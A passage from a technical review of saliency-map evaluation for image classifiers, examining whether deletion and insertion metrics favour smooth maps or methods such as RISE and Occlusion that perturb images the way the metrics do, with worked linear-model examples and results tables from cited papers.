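5. Repeat with new masks, 8,000 times for a ResNet50, and average the masks with the class scores as weights.

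The RISE map is a weighted sum of smooth masks, so it can't contain much detail finer than a grid cell (about 32×32 pixels). Replacing all 8,000 class scores with random numbers would leave it just as smooth. Its smoothness is therefore no evidence that the model relies on broad regions.

Petsiuk and colleagues used the coarse grid because masking each pixel independently can cause large swings in the class score, much as adversarial images do, and requires far more samples. A 7×7 grid has $2^{49}$ possible patterns, compared with $2^{50{,}176}$ for independent masking of 224×224 pixels.

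As a result, similarity to the metric and smoothness are confounded in RISE. Comparing RISE at several grid sizes would not isolate the effect of smoothness, because a finer grid would make the maps grainier but also change the perturbations and make the estimate noisier.

### The best map for a linear model

A linear model shows more exactly what it means for a map to match a metric. Picard and colleagues worked out which maps get the best deletion score for

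$$f(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_ix_i.$$

Suppose that the fill value is zero and that the map removes pixel $i$ at step $r_i$. The pixel adds $w_ix_i$ to every reading before its removal, including the reading for the intact image. The readings therefore add up to

$$(d+1)\,b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}r_iw_ix_i.$$

This sum is smallest when the pixels with the largest contributions go first, so the best order ranks pixels by gradient times input, $w_ix_i$. Occlusion with a one-pixel patch gives exactly these values, because covering a pixel removes its contribution. Integrated gradients starting from an all-zero image put the pixels in the same order, and so does RISE if it masks each pixel independently. Two gradient-based methods and two perturbation-based methods share the best possible score here because they all compare the pixel with zero, as the test does, whether they compute derivatives or query altered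 images.

The map that scores best depends on how the test perturbs pixels. Picard and colleagues also considered a test that adds uniform random noise to a pixel instead of setting it to zero. The pixel's own value then has no effect on the change in output, and the best order depends only on the gradient, $w_i$. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and value 1, and another has weight 2 and value 4. The second contributes 8 to the output and the first only 3, so a map scores better under zero fill if it ranks the second pixel higher. Under added noise, it scores better if it ranks the first higher, because the first has the larger gradient. Both rankings are correct about the model, but one measures how much each pixel contributes to the output and the other measures how sensitive the output is to changes in each pixel.

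The same maps are best for insertion, so subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score does not remove the dependence on the fill value. Picard and colleagues ranked 12 attribution methods on a ResNet50 by this difference, using ten fill values, and the ranking still changed with the fill value. The proof for linear models does not establish why the ranking changed in a deep network, where unfamiliar inputs also affect the scores.

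### A four-pixel example

A small linear model shows how smoothing affects this match. Take $f=3x_1-x_2+2x_3$ on an image of four pixels in a row, all with value 1. The model ignores $x_4$. The true contributions are $(3,-1,2,0)$, and averaging them over the whole row gives the flattened map $(1,1,1,1)$. The flattened map leaves every pixel tied, so suppose that the test removes its pixels from left to right. With zero fill, the outputs are:

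| Map | Removal order | Outputs, starting with the intact image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True contributions | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 4, 1, −1, −1, 0 | 3 |
| Flattened map | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 1, 2, 0, 0 | 7 |

A lower sum is better, so smoothing makes the score worse. Picard and colleagues leave the intact image out of their sum, which would lower both totals by 4 and leave the gap unchanged. The left-to-right order also gives the flattened map a better score than its average of 10 over all 24 possible orders.

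In this linear model, removing a pixel changes the output by the same amount whichever other pixels are missing, so mask shape has no effect and smoothing has no compensating benefit. Any advantage that contiguous or scattered masks have in practice must come from redundancy or from the network's nonlinear response, both of which this model lacks.

The result changes if the test removes pixels only in fixed pairs, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Removing either pair lowers the output by 2. The flattened map's scores and the true contributions ($3-1=2$ and $2+0=2$) both add up to 2 in each pair, so both predict every drop exactly. A test that works in pairs therefore cannot distinguish a map that singles out pixel 1 from one that spreads its importance onto pixel 2, even though pixel 2 lowers the output.

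A perturbation-based method that removes pixels in the same pairs produces the flattened map on its own. Occlusion with a two-pixel patch measures a drop of 2 for each pair, and splitting this drop equally gives every pixel a score of 1. RISE gives all four pixels a score of 3 if its masks keep or remove each pair as a unit. If it masks each pixel independently, the scores are $(3.5,\,1.5,\,3,\,2)$, which preserves the correct order.

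This holds for linear models in general. When every pixel has an average mask value of one half, as in RISE, the expected map is

$$S(\lambda)=\text{constant}+2\sum_{j}\mathrm{Cov}(M_j,M_\lambda)\,w_jx_j.$$

The covariance is large for pixels that the masks tend to keep together. RISE therefore gives a blurred version of the gradient times the input, and the masks determine the blur. With a 7×7 grid, the blur extends nearly two grid cells, or roughly 70 pixels. A test that removes single pixels from a linear model's input penalises this blur much more than a test that removes regions about as large as the grid cells.

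### Infidelity and the choice of perturbation

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) builds a metric on the same comparison between predicted and actual drops. Let $\delta$ be a random change that the test subtracts from the image, and let $\Phi$ be the attribution map. The infidelity of the map is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\left(\delta^{\top}\Phi-\left(f(x)-f(x-\delta)\right)\right)^2\right].$$

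The term $\delta^{\top}\Phi$ is the drop that the map predicts, and $f(x)-f(x-\delta)$ is the drop that occurs. A lower value is better. Finding the map with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares regression of the actual drops on the changes, with the solution

$$\Phi^{*}=\left(\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(f(x)-f(x-\delta)\right)\right]$$

whenever the inverse exists.

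The map that minimises infidelity depends on how the evaluator chooses $\delta$. If each change is tiny and affects one pixel, the best map is the plain gradient. If each change sets one pixel to zero, the best map gives each pixel the drop in output caused by removing it, divided by the pixel's value. The 2019 paper shows that many existing methods minimise infidelity for some choice of perturbation. The circularity therefore extends beyond Occlusion and RISE, since a test with tiny single-pixel changes would favour the plain gradient in the same way.

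In the four-pixel example, the true map has an infidelity of zero for any choice of $\delta$. The flattened map has an infidelity of 2.5 if the test sets one randomly chosen pixel to zero, because its squared errors are 4, 4, 1 and 1. Its infidelity is zero if the test removes only the two fixed pairs. The inverse in the formula then does not exist, because every map with a total of 2 in each pair fits perfectly. A standard way to break such ties in regression is to choose the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which here is $(1,1,1,1)$. Coarse perturbations can therefore lead to a smooth map by default, even when the model treats neighbouring pixels very differently.

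The paper also reports that the right amount of smoothing can both lower infidelity and make explanations more stable under small changes to the input. This smoothing averages explanations over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does, so the result is not evidence about blurring a finished map.

### Why no map suits every perturbation

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that no map can predict the response to every kind of perturbation unless the model is itself simple, so an evaluator cannot generally avoid the problem by finding one. In the theorem, an explanation is a simple model $g$, such as a linear one, that approximates the real model $f$ around an image. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model of this kind can achieve over the whole input space. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood of the image, there is another neighbourhood in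 which its worst error is at least $d$.

The proof starts with the input $x_{\text{adv}}$, where the explanation's error is largest. That error is at least $d$, because every simple model has a worst-case error of at least $d$. The proof then uses the straight line from the original image to $x_{\text{adv}}$ as the new neighbourhood. The argument works for any kind of model or data.

Suppose a model detects whether at least one of two eyes is visible. Its output is $\max(x_1,x_2)$, and both pixels have the value 1. Covering one eye doesn't change the output, so Occlusion gives both eyes a score of zero. The linear explanation with these scores, a constant output of 1, is exactly right when a test covers one eye. If the test covers both, the output falls to 0 and the explanation is wrong by 1. No linear explanation is right for all four combinations of covered and visible eyes. The best one,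 $\tfrac14+\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$, is wrong by $\tfrac14$ for each combination.

RISE handles this model better than Occlusion. With independent masks, each eye scores 1, because the output is 1 whenever that eye is visible. An irrelevant third pixel scores 0.75, the probability that at least one eye is visible. Occlusion measures the response to small changes to the intact image, whereas RISE measures it with about half the image dimmed. Deletion starts near the intact image and later has about half of it removed, so a method can resemble one stage of the test more than another.

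The theorem does not apply to linear models explained by linear functions, where $d$ is zero. It also guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may consist of images that no sensible evaluator would use. But it does rule out a standard of accuracy that is independent of perturbations for this kind of explanation. Anyone who calls one map more accurate than another must specify which changes the maps should predict, and some methods will match those changes better than others.

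### Optimising the metric directly

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examines the extreme case of a match between method and metric. It calls a metric solvable if a search procedure can find the explanation that scores best on it. It applies this idea to two metrics from language research, where the features are words instead of pixels. Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction falls when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency measures how well the prediction is preserved when only those words remain. These metrics closely resemble deletion and insertion.

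The paper finds its explanations by beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the best at each step. In a suite of evaluations, the explanations performed comparably to or better than those from existing methods such as LIME, and the paper recommends them for practical use.

When a method is designed to optimise a metric, a good score on that metric shows only that the search worked. The score could be high because the explanation is faithful or because the search found something the metric is biased towards, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. Occlusion and RISE could benefit from a weaker version of the same effect.

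Optimising a map directly for a metric also helps to separate fit to the metric from smoothness. Images have too many removal orders to check them all, since even 16 patches have about 21 trillion, but an approximate search could still lower the deletion score. On a convolutional network that has not been retrained, the result might well be scattered specks, because randomly scattered maps beat smooth random maps on deletion with a zero fill. The map that best fits that metric would then be grainy. RISE maps are smooth because of their masks, and the deletion score does not require smoothness.

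### Do matching methods win?

If sharing a procedure with the metric were enough to produce high scores, Occlusion and RISE should both do well. *Saliency strikes back* compared them in 2024 using a ResNet50 on 1,280 ImageNet images. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for some of the methods it tested, so higher is better. Sobol and HSIC are perturbation-based methods that mask several regions at once and estimate statistically how strongly the output depends on each.

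| Method | Type | Zero fill | Noise fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Perturbation | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Sobol | Perturbation | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| HSIC | Perturbation | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Occlusion | Perturbation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| VarGrad | Gradient | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradient | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Plain gradient | Gradient | 0.18 | 0.17 |

With a zero fill, Occlusion scored 0.20, barely above the plain gradient and well below RISE's 0.41. Another table in the same paper gives 0.17 for Occlusion on the same network. It also scored poorly on two newer networks, with 0.05 against RISE's 0.13 on ConvNeXt, and 0.09 against 0.18 on a vision transformer, where it only equalled the plain gradient. Occlusion produces smooth maps and its method resembles deletion, so these two properties together do not guarantee a high score.

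The two-eye example suggests a reason. *Saliency strikes back* notes that Occlusion misses interactions between regions because it covers them one at a time. Objects in photographs often have several parts, any one of which is enough to recognise them. A method that never removes two of these parts together may rank them too low, and a deletion test would then need many steps to remove them all.

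Occlusion had also come last in the original comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues. On their second network, VGG16, it scored 0.116 for deletion and 0.592 for insertion, worse on both than Grad-CAM at 0.109 and 0.615. RISE scored best on this network too, but its lead on deletion was tiny, with a score of 0.098 (standard deviation 0.0025 over three runs) against 0.101 for LIME. On insertion, it scored 0.666 against LIME's 0.617. Only the deletion test shares RISE's zero fill, so a shared fill value does not explain the larger lead on insertion.

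Changing the fill still gives some support to the circularity argument. When *Saliency strikes back* replaced the zero fill with noise, RISE fell from 0.41 to 0.34 and lost first place to HSIC. Integrated gradients, which usually start from an all-zero image, fell from 0.24 to 0.06, while the plain gradient hardly changed. We would expect this pattern from the linear model, because RISE and integrated gradients compare pixels with zero and the plain gradient does not. But VarGrad, which has no fill value in its definition, also fell, from 0.36 to 0.16, so matching fill values can be only part of the explanation.

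HiPe's results are mixed as well. The method replaces large overlapping regions with their own average colour, records how far the class score drops, and then divides the most influential regions into smaller ones. Cooper and colleagues compared nine methods on two collections of photographs. HiPe's insertion score was 0.68 on MS COCO, just ahead of Grad-CAM at 0.67, and the two tied at 0.67 on PASCAL VOC. On deletion, HiPe ranked seventh on MS COCO and sixth on PASCAL VOC. Its similarity to the metrics should have helped on both tests. It may have done better on insertion because a region's average colour is closer to the blurred starting image of their insertion test than to the zeros used in their deletion test.

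Their comparison also included Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the mask that changes the output most. This search is even closer to optimising a removal test, yet on MS COCO the method scored 0.63 for insertion and 0.45 for deletion, near the bottom on both. Its maps are almost binary, so they provide little basis for choosing which pixels inside the selected region to insert or delete first.

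HiPe uses no smoothing, and Cooper and colleagues report that softening its masks by bilinear interpolation, as RISE does, slightly reduced performance. This is a little evidence that soft edges are unnecessary. It doesn't test whether contiguity helps, because HiPe maps are made of solid blocks, so their top-ranked pixels form contiguous regions even without smoothing.

In *Why do These Match?*, Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) in effect tested whether a method scores better when its perturbations resemble the metric's. They explained models that judge how similar two images are, and their insertion and deletion tests altered only one image of each pair. They computed attribution maps either by perturbing only that image, as the tests did, or by perturbing both. On fashion photographs, perturbing one image instead of both improved RISE's insertion score from 58.5 to 61.2 and its deletion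 score from 50.6 to 46.8.

On fashion photographs, two other methods also did better with the one-image version in both tests. On animal photographs, the one-image version was better in only two of six comparisons. It was better in eight of twelve overall, which is weak evidence that matching helps. Plummer and colleagues suggest another cause, that perturbing both images makes the similarity scores noisier.

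Their results also show how much a ranking of perturbation-based methods can depend on the images. LIME had the best deletion score on animals but the worst scores on both tests for clothing. Plummer and colleagues point out that LIME's patches of similar pixels can isolate whole parts of an animal but fit poorly when the important features lie along an edge, such as the cut of a dress.

These results count against the strong claim that perturbation-based methods score better simply because they perturb. A weaker claim, that they score better when their perturbations match the metric's, is harder to reject, because a defender can always say that a losing method did not match closely enough. To be testable, this claim has to specify in advance what counts as a match. A method's score should then rise as its fill value, patch size and share of removed pixels approach the metric's. Most comparisons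 so far have changed several of these at once.

The pointing game, which removes nothing from the image, is a partial check on RISE. A map scores a hit if its highest point falls on an object that people have marked. Petsiuk and colleagues reported 87.3% for RISE on PASCAL VOC with VGG16, against 80.0% for the next best method. With a ResNet50, RISE reached 88.9% and a method based on the network's activations reached 90.6%. RISE is therefore competitive even when the metric doesn't share its procedure. But the pointing game measures agreement with people, and it may also favour smooth maps, since an isolated noisy pixel is less likely to be their highest point.

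### When a match is a fault

Whether a match between method and metric is a fault depends on what faithfulness means. Suppose an engineer wants to predict how a classifier will respond when dirt covers part of a camera lens. A map that predicts this response well should score highly, and optimising the metric directly is a sensible way to get such a map. The removed regions only need to resemble real dirt in shape and fill value.

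The match becomes a problem if faithfulness means reflecting what the model used on the intact image. Removing pixels measures this only indirectly and introduces errors, which a method that removes pixels in the same way can share. Suppose a grey patch over an empty sky looks like a balloon to the network and lowers the score for "bird" by 0.3, although the sky added nothing to the original score. Occlusion with grey patches gives the sky an importance of 0.3. In a deletion test with the same grey fill, removing the sky also lowers the score, so the occlusion map does better than a map that correctly ignores the sky.

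Smoothness makes such shared errors more likely. Under deletion, a smooth map produces solid masks, so the resulting images look much like those Occlusion used to compute the map. A grainy map may never produce anything like Occlusion's grey patch. Smoothness therefore helps recreate the conditions under which the map's scores were right, including any artefacts.

Blurring a gradient map gives it similarly solid masks. *Saliency strikes back* filtered finished maps of the plain gradient and raised their score from 0.18 to 0.28, above Occlusion's 0.20, although the paper had chosen the filter strength to maximise this score. The filter never queried the model on altered images, so the gain cannot come from perturbing images as the test does.

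## The rival explanation: smoothing removes noise from gradients

Filtering a gradient map can raise its score without querying the model on altered images. The simplest explanation would be that filtering makes the map better. On this view, a gradient map mixes real importance with fine-grained noise that scrambles the ranking of the pixels, and smoothing restores the ranking. Occlusion and RISE would then score well partly because their maps never contained this noise. *Saliency strikes back* argued for this explanation in 2024. It traced the noise to particular layers of the network, filtered it out and measured the improvement.

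### Measuring grain by frequency

Any map is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths. The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of cycles it completes across the image. A broad blob consists mostly of low frequencies, while a checkerboard of single pixels has the highest possible frequency, which is 112 cycles in an image 224 pixels wide. A Fourier transform gives the strength of each pattern in a map. A low-pass filter keeps only the patterns below a chosen cut-off frequency.

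For each attribution method, *Saliency strikes back* averaged these strengths over 1,000 images and all directions to get one curve of strength against frequency. The slope of a straight line fitted to this curve summarises the texture of the maps, where a steep downward slope means they are smooth and a slope near zero means they have a lot of fine detail. The plain gradient and its relatives had more high-frequency power than Occlusion, RISE and other perturbation-based methods, with Grad-CAM in between.

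A removal test uses only the order of a map's values, so its score is more closely related to the total variation of the masks than to this slope.

### How pooling creates a checkerboard

Many convolutional networks contain max-pooling layers, which shrink an array by keeping only the largest value in each small window. On the way back through such a layer, the whole gradient goes to the position that held the largest value, and the other positions get zero. An average-pooling layer outputs the mean of the window instead, so it shares the gradient equally. A gradient of 4 arriving at a 2×2 window becomes:

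```
max-pooling      average-pooling
4 0              1 1
0 0              1 1
```

*Saliency strikes back* measured the frequency slope of the gradient at every layer of a ResNet50 and found a jump towards finer detail at each max-pooling layer between the network's main blocks. An untrained ResNet50 with random weights had similar jumps, so the pattern comes from the architecture rather than training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling weakened the jumps. In VGG16, the convolutional layers smoothed the gradient within each block, and the next max-pooling layer made it grainy again.

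The pooling window's step size, or stride, also mattered. In VGG16, a stride of one pixel added less high-frequency content than a stride of two. Increasing the stride from two to four made little further difference.

A pattern that doesn't depend on training can still describe the network accurately. A max-pooling layer ignores the smaller values in its window, so the checkerboard correctly describes the response to very small changes. But removing a pixel is a large change, and a different value in the window may then become the largest.

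Suppose that a model outputs the larger of two pixels, with values 1.0 and 0.9. Its gradient is (1, 0), and multiplying by the input gives the map (1, 0). Averaging the two scores gives (0.5, 0.5). With a zero fill, the maps predict these drops:

| Pixels removed | Actual drop | Original map | Averaged map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

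In this example, smoothing makes the explanation more accurate for removals but less accurate for small changes. When pixels are removed, the squared errors add up to 0.81 for the original map and 0.41 for the averaged one. But if the first pixel darkens by 0.05, the original gradient predicts the drop exactly, while the averaged gradient predicts half of it.

### Predicting small changes with a filtered gradient

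*Saliency strikes back* argues that fine detail contributes little even for small changes. If $\varepsilon$ is a small change to the image, the gradient predicts the new output as

$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x).$$

The experiment measured the error of this prediction when it was made from the original gradient and from filtered versions. The cut-offs ranged from 224, which leaves the gradient unchanged, down to 5, which keeps only very broad patterns. Filtered gradients predicted the output nearly as well as the original. Replacing the gradient with zeros, random noise or its own shuffled values gave much larger errors.

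On ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the most heavily filtered gradient had about a tenth of the error of zeros or shuffled values. A smooth bump at a random position had at least twice the filtered gradient's error, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the filtered gradient's low error.

The paper concludes that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise. The strength of this conclusion depends on which small changes the test uses. Suppose the gradient over four pixels is (3, 1, 3, 1) and a filter turns it into (2, 2, 2, 2). If every pixel brightens by 0.1, both versions predict a rise of 0.8. If only the first pixel brightens, the original predicts 0.3 and the filtered version 0.2. A smooth change cannot reveal an error in the fine detail, because the effects of the discarded patterns cancel out across the pixels. Removal tests can reveal such an error because they often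 change one pixel and leave its neighbour alone.

### The FORGrad filter

FORGrad, the method that *Saliency strikes back* proposes, chooses a separate cut-off for each combination of network and attribution method:

1. Filter the gradients at a range of cut-offs and compute the resulting maps for 1,280 ImageNet images.
2. Calculate the average insertion score minus deletion score at each cut-off, and keep the cut-off with the highest value.
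3. For new images, apply this filter to the gradient before the attribution method turns it into a map.

On a different set of 1,280 images, the scores on a ResNet50 were:

| Method | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (Saliency) | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Input × gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
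| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Filtering raised SmoothGrad's score from well below Grad-CAM's 0.31 to above it. RISE still had the best score, 0.41, but took 626 seconds to explain 100 images, compared with 48 for filtered SmoothGrad. Filtering did not improve the scores of VarGrad or SmoothGrad-Squared.

The way the cut-off was chosen limits what these gains can show. The options included no filtering, so the chosen filter could not lower the average score on the images used to select it. Testing on separate images rules out a filter that merely suited the first set, but not one that merely suits the metric. If insertion minus deletion rewarded smoothness for reasons unrelated to the model, the selection would favour a filter that raised the score this way, and the gain would carry over to new images just as well. The results establish that filtering can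 reliably raise this score, but not that it makes the maps more faithful.

The other measurements in the paper give the noise explanation mixed support. The cut-off that maximised μFidelity did not always maximise insertion minus deletion. If filtering only removed noise, we would expect the best cut-offs for the two metrics to agree more closely, although μFidelity itself favours scattered maps.

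A statistical comparison across methods and networks found clear evidence that filtering changed insertion scores, with a Bayes factor of 11.3, meaning the data were about 11 times as likely under a model with an effect as under one without. For deletion, the Bayes factor was only 1.8. A more accurate ranking should help on both tests, but losing the advantage of scattered masks could cancel the benefit on deletion.

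Better support for the noise explanation comes from filtering at different stages. *Saliency strikes back* compared filtering the gradient with filtering the finished map:

| Method | No filter | Finished map filtered | Gradient filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

If only the smoothness of the finished map mattered, filtering that map directly should work at least as well as smoothing the gradient. In the most informative case, input × gradient, smoothing the gradient before multiplying it by the photograph scored higher than smoothing the finished map, even though the multiplication puts the photograph's fine detail back into the map.

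The SmoothGrad result is harder to interpret. Averaging and filtering give the same result in either order, so the gap between 0.32 and 0.37 must come from another step or from a different cut-off. The method may take absolute values before the finished map is filtered, which would stop positive and negative noise in neighbouring pixels from cancelling.

### Smoothing as an explanation of a different function

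Two spectral analyses from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm explain the grain differently and are more cautious about removing it. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* begins with the effect of differentiation. Suppose that a model's output depends on one pixel as

$$f(x)=\sin x+0.1\sin 50x.$$

Suppose a model's output depends on a pixel value $x$ as $\sin x+0.1\sin 50x$, a broad wave plus a fast ripple. The derivative is $\cos x+5\cos 50x$, so the ripple has a tenth of the broad wave's amplitude in the output but five times its amplitude in the gradient. However much the pixel changes, the ripple can change the output by at most 0.2, compared with 2 for the broad wave. The gradient therefore exaggerates how much the ripple matters when the pixel is removed.

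Frequency here means how quickly the output varies with a pixel's value, not how quickly a map varies across the image. The paper finds that features with fine spatial detail are more likely to have high frequencies in this sense too.

SmoothGrad's averaging weakens the ripple. For SmoothGrad-Squared with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the analysis shows that a component of frequency $\omega$ receives the weight

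$$\omega^2e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}.$$

This weight is largest at $\omega=1/(2\sqrt{2}\pi\sigma)$, so doubling the noise level $\sigma$ halves the frequency with the most weight in the map. The paper also proves that SmoothGrad-Squared can give contradictory attributions at different noise levels. The amount of smoothing therefore determines which part of the model's behaviour a map describes, and no setting simply separates signal from noise.

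*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that smoothing produces an explanation of a surrogate, a smoother function that stands in for the network. For example, a ReLU, a common network component, outputs its input if this is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope at −0.5 is 0. Adding noise with standard deviation 1 to that input puts 31% of the noisy copies above zero, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is 0.31. This is the exact slope of a blurred ReLU, which is part of the surrogate and not the network.

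A spatial filter like FORGrad's has a similar interpretation. Let $B$ be a symmetric blur and $x_0$ the image. The filtered gradient $B\nabla f(x_0)$ is the exact gradient at $x_0$ of

$$\tilde f(x)=f\left(x_0+B(x-x_0)\right).$$

This function blurs any change to the image before the network receives it. The filtered gradient therefore correctly describes how the network responds to blurred changes, while the original gradient describes its response to every small change, including changes in fine detail.

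To measure the cost of smoothing, the 2025 paper converts each map's scores to ranks and calculates the map's expected frequency,

$$EF=\int\omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega,$$

where $S(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency $\omega$. A lower value means a smoother map. The full explanation gap is the squared difference between the gradients of the network and the surrogate, added up over the data. Most surrogates exist only implicitly, so the paper uses the absolute difference in expected frequency between a method's map and the plain gradient map as a stand-in.

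The table gives some of the results, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000. The first two networks were trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and the other two on ImageNet itself.

| Network | Expected frequency of plain gradient | SmoothGrad gap | Grad-CAM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.104 | 0.097 |
| Convolutional, smoothed ReLU | 0.202 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
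| ResNet50 | 0.263 | 0.017 | 0.130 |
| ViT-B16 | 0.222 | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Grad-CAM had the largest gap on both ImageNet networks. Training with a smoothed ReLU roughly halved the expected frequency of the plain gradient, with no smoothing of the explanation afterwards. The graininess of the gradient therefore depends on the network's activation function as well as its pooling layers, and a smooth map can be an exact gradient if the network is smooth.

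The smoother networks also had lower validation accuracy when trained without an accuracy limit. This suggests that some of the sharp behaviour helps classification. If so, filtering it out of a map hides something the model uses. But smoothed networks are harder to train, which could lower their accuracy even if sharp behaviour didn't help classification.

The gap is a weak measure of faithfulness. It is zero for the plain gradient by definition, so it cannot detect a fault in that gradient. It also compares only average frequencies, so a random map with the same average frequency as the plain gradient would have no gap. A large gap shows that a method changed the map's texture, but not that it made the map worse at identifying what the model used.

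### A test that removes no pixels

If smoothing improved scores only by changing the shape of the removed region, it should not help on a test that leaves the image intact. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, extended a 2022 study that included such a test. They joined four images of different classes into a 2×2 grid and computed an attribution map for one of the classes. The localisation score is the share of positive attribution that falls in that class's cell, so a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The grids used only images that the network had classified individually with at least 99% confidence.

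In one experiment, finished attribution maps were blurred with Gaussian kernels from 9 to 257 pixels wide. On VGG19, wider kernels improved localisation for integrated gradients and input × gradient. With the widest kernel, integrated gradients outperformed Grad-CAM at the network's last convolutional layer. On ResNet152, blurring helped integrated gradients but not input × gradient.

Rao and colleagues show the localisation scores as box plots, but they also give rank correlations between each method's scores and Grad-CAM's. A high correlation means that the two methods do well and badly on the same grids:

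| Map | No blur | 9 pixels | 33 pixels | 129 pixels | 257 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet152 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Input × gradient, VGG19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Input × gradient, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The gains probably come from cancellation between positive and negative attributions. Suppose the correct cell contains attributions of 5 and −3, and another cell contains 4 and −4. The correct cell has 5 of the 9 units of positive attribution, so the localisation score is 0.56. Averaging within each cell leaves a total of 2 in the correct cell and 0 in the other, which raises the score to 1. The original map already contained this net evidence, but the localisation score counted the positive values and ignored the negative ones beside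 them.

If a map has only positive scores, blurring changes its localisation score only by moving attribution across cell borders. If its positive and negative scores are random, the expected localisation score is 0.25 before and after blurring. Blurring systematically improves the score only when there is more net positive attribution in the correct cell than elsewhere. The gain is therefore good evidence that some gradient maps contain a real signal that fine-grained variation obscures.

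The improvement also depended on the network. The systematic gain for input × gradient disappeared when VGG19 included batch normalisation, which recentres the values passed between layers. Rao and colleagues suggest that recentring effectively randomises the signs of individual contributions, so summing neighbouring contributions no longer gives a useful local total.

In a stricter version of the test, each cell had its own classifier with no connections from the other cells, so no pixel outside the correct cell could affect the output. Unblurred gradient maps localised almost perfectly, and blurring made them slightly worse because it spread attribution across the cell borders.

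Neither version tests whether a map picks out the right pixels within a cell. The blurs are also very wide. A 257-pixel kernel has a standard deviation of about 64 pixels, compared with one pixel for the Gaussian filter that Song and colleagues tested with ROAR. A blur that helps locate the right quarter of a grid could still move importance from a bird's beak to the sky beside it.

### What each explanation predicts

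If a metric rewards smooth maps whatever their content, the benefit of filtering should depend on the masks and not on which layers produced the grain. If filtering removes noise created by pooling and striding, the benefit should be smaller in networks without these operations. Vision transformers have no max-pooling, and *Saliency strikes back* did find smaller gains for them. Averaged over the same seven gradient-based methods, insertion minus deletion changed as follows:

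| Network | Before filtering | After filtering | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Vision transformer | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, uses strided layers but no max-pooling. Its gain is close to ResNet50's, so max-pooling cannot be the only source of the benefit. The average includes a loss for integrated gradients on ConvNeXt, from 0.11 to 0.07.

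The smaller gain for the transformer fits the noise explanation, but a pure metric effect would also produce it. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* reports that the plain gradient has a lower expected frequency on ViT-B16 than on ResNet50. Filtering changes the masks less when the map is already fairly smooth, so any reward for compact masks would also be smaller. The gain depends on the network's layers under both explanations, because the layers affect how smooth the map is.

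The size of the difference is also open to interpretation, because scores on the transformer started lower and the relative gain was 14%, compared with 20% on ResNet50. It is also unclear whether the transformer lacks striding, since turning patches into tokens is equivalent to applying a filter with a large stride.

Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling in the same architecture would be a closer comparison than switching to a transformer. *Saliency strikes back* made this replacement to study the frequencies in the gradient, but did not report insertion or deletion scores for the altered networks. Those scores could separate the two explanations only if the maps from the original and altered networks were equally grainy before filtering.

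In the same paper, scattered random maps scored better than smooth ones on insertion minus deletion, which is evidence against a general reward for smoothness. But a metric might reward smoothness only when a map highlights roughly the right place. Under insertion, a smooth map restores an intact region early, which helps the network only if that region contains something recognisable. A bump at a random position often misses the object, whereas a blurred gradient map usually covers some of it. Filtering could then raise the insertion score by joining up pixels on the object, even if it didn't make the importance assigned to individual pixels more accurate.

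The balance between the two explanations may also differ between metrics. Under ROAR, blurring an attribution map made without using the model appeared to improve it, and noise reduction cannot explain that gain.

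## How to separate smoothness from faithfulness in an evaluation

An evaluator can estimate how much of a removal score comes from spatial arrangement alone by scoring a random map that is as smooth as the map under test but made without using the model. If the real map scores no better than this matched random map, its score is not evidence that it is faithful.

### Matched random maps

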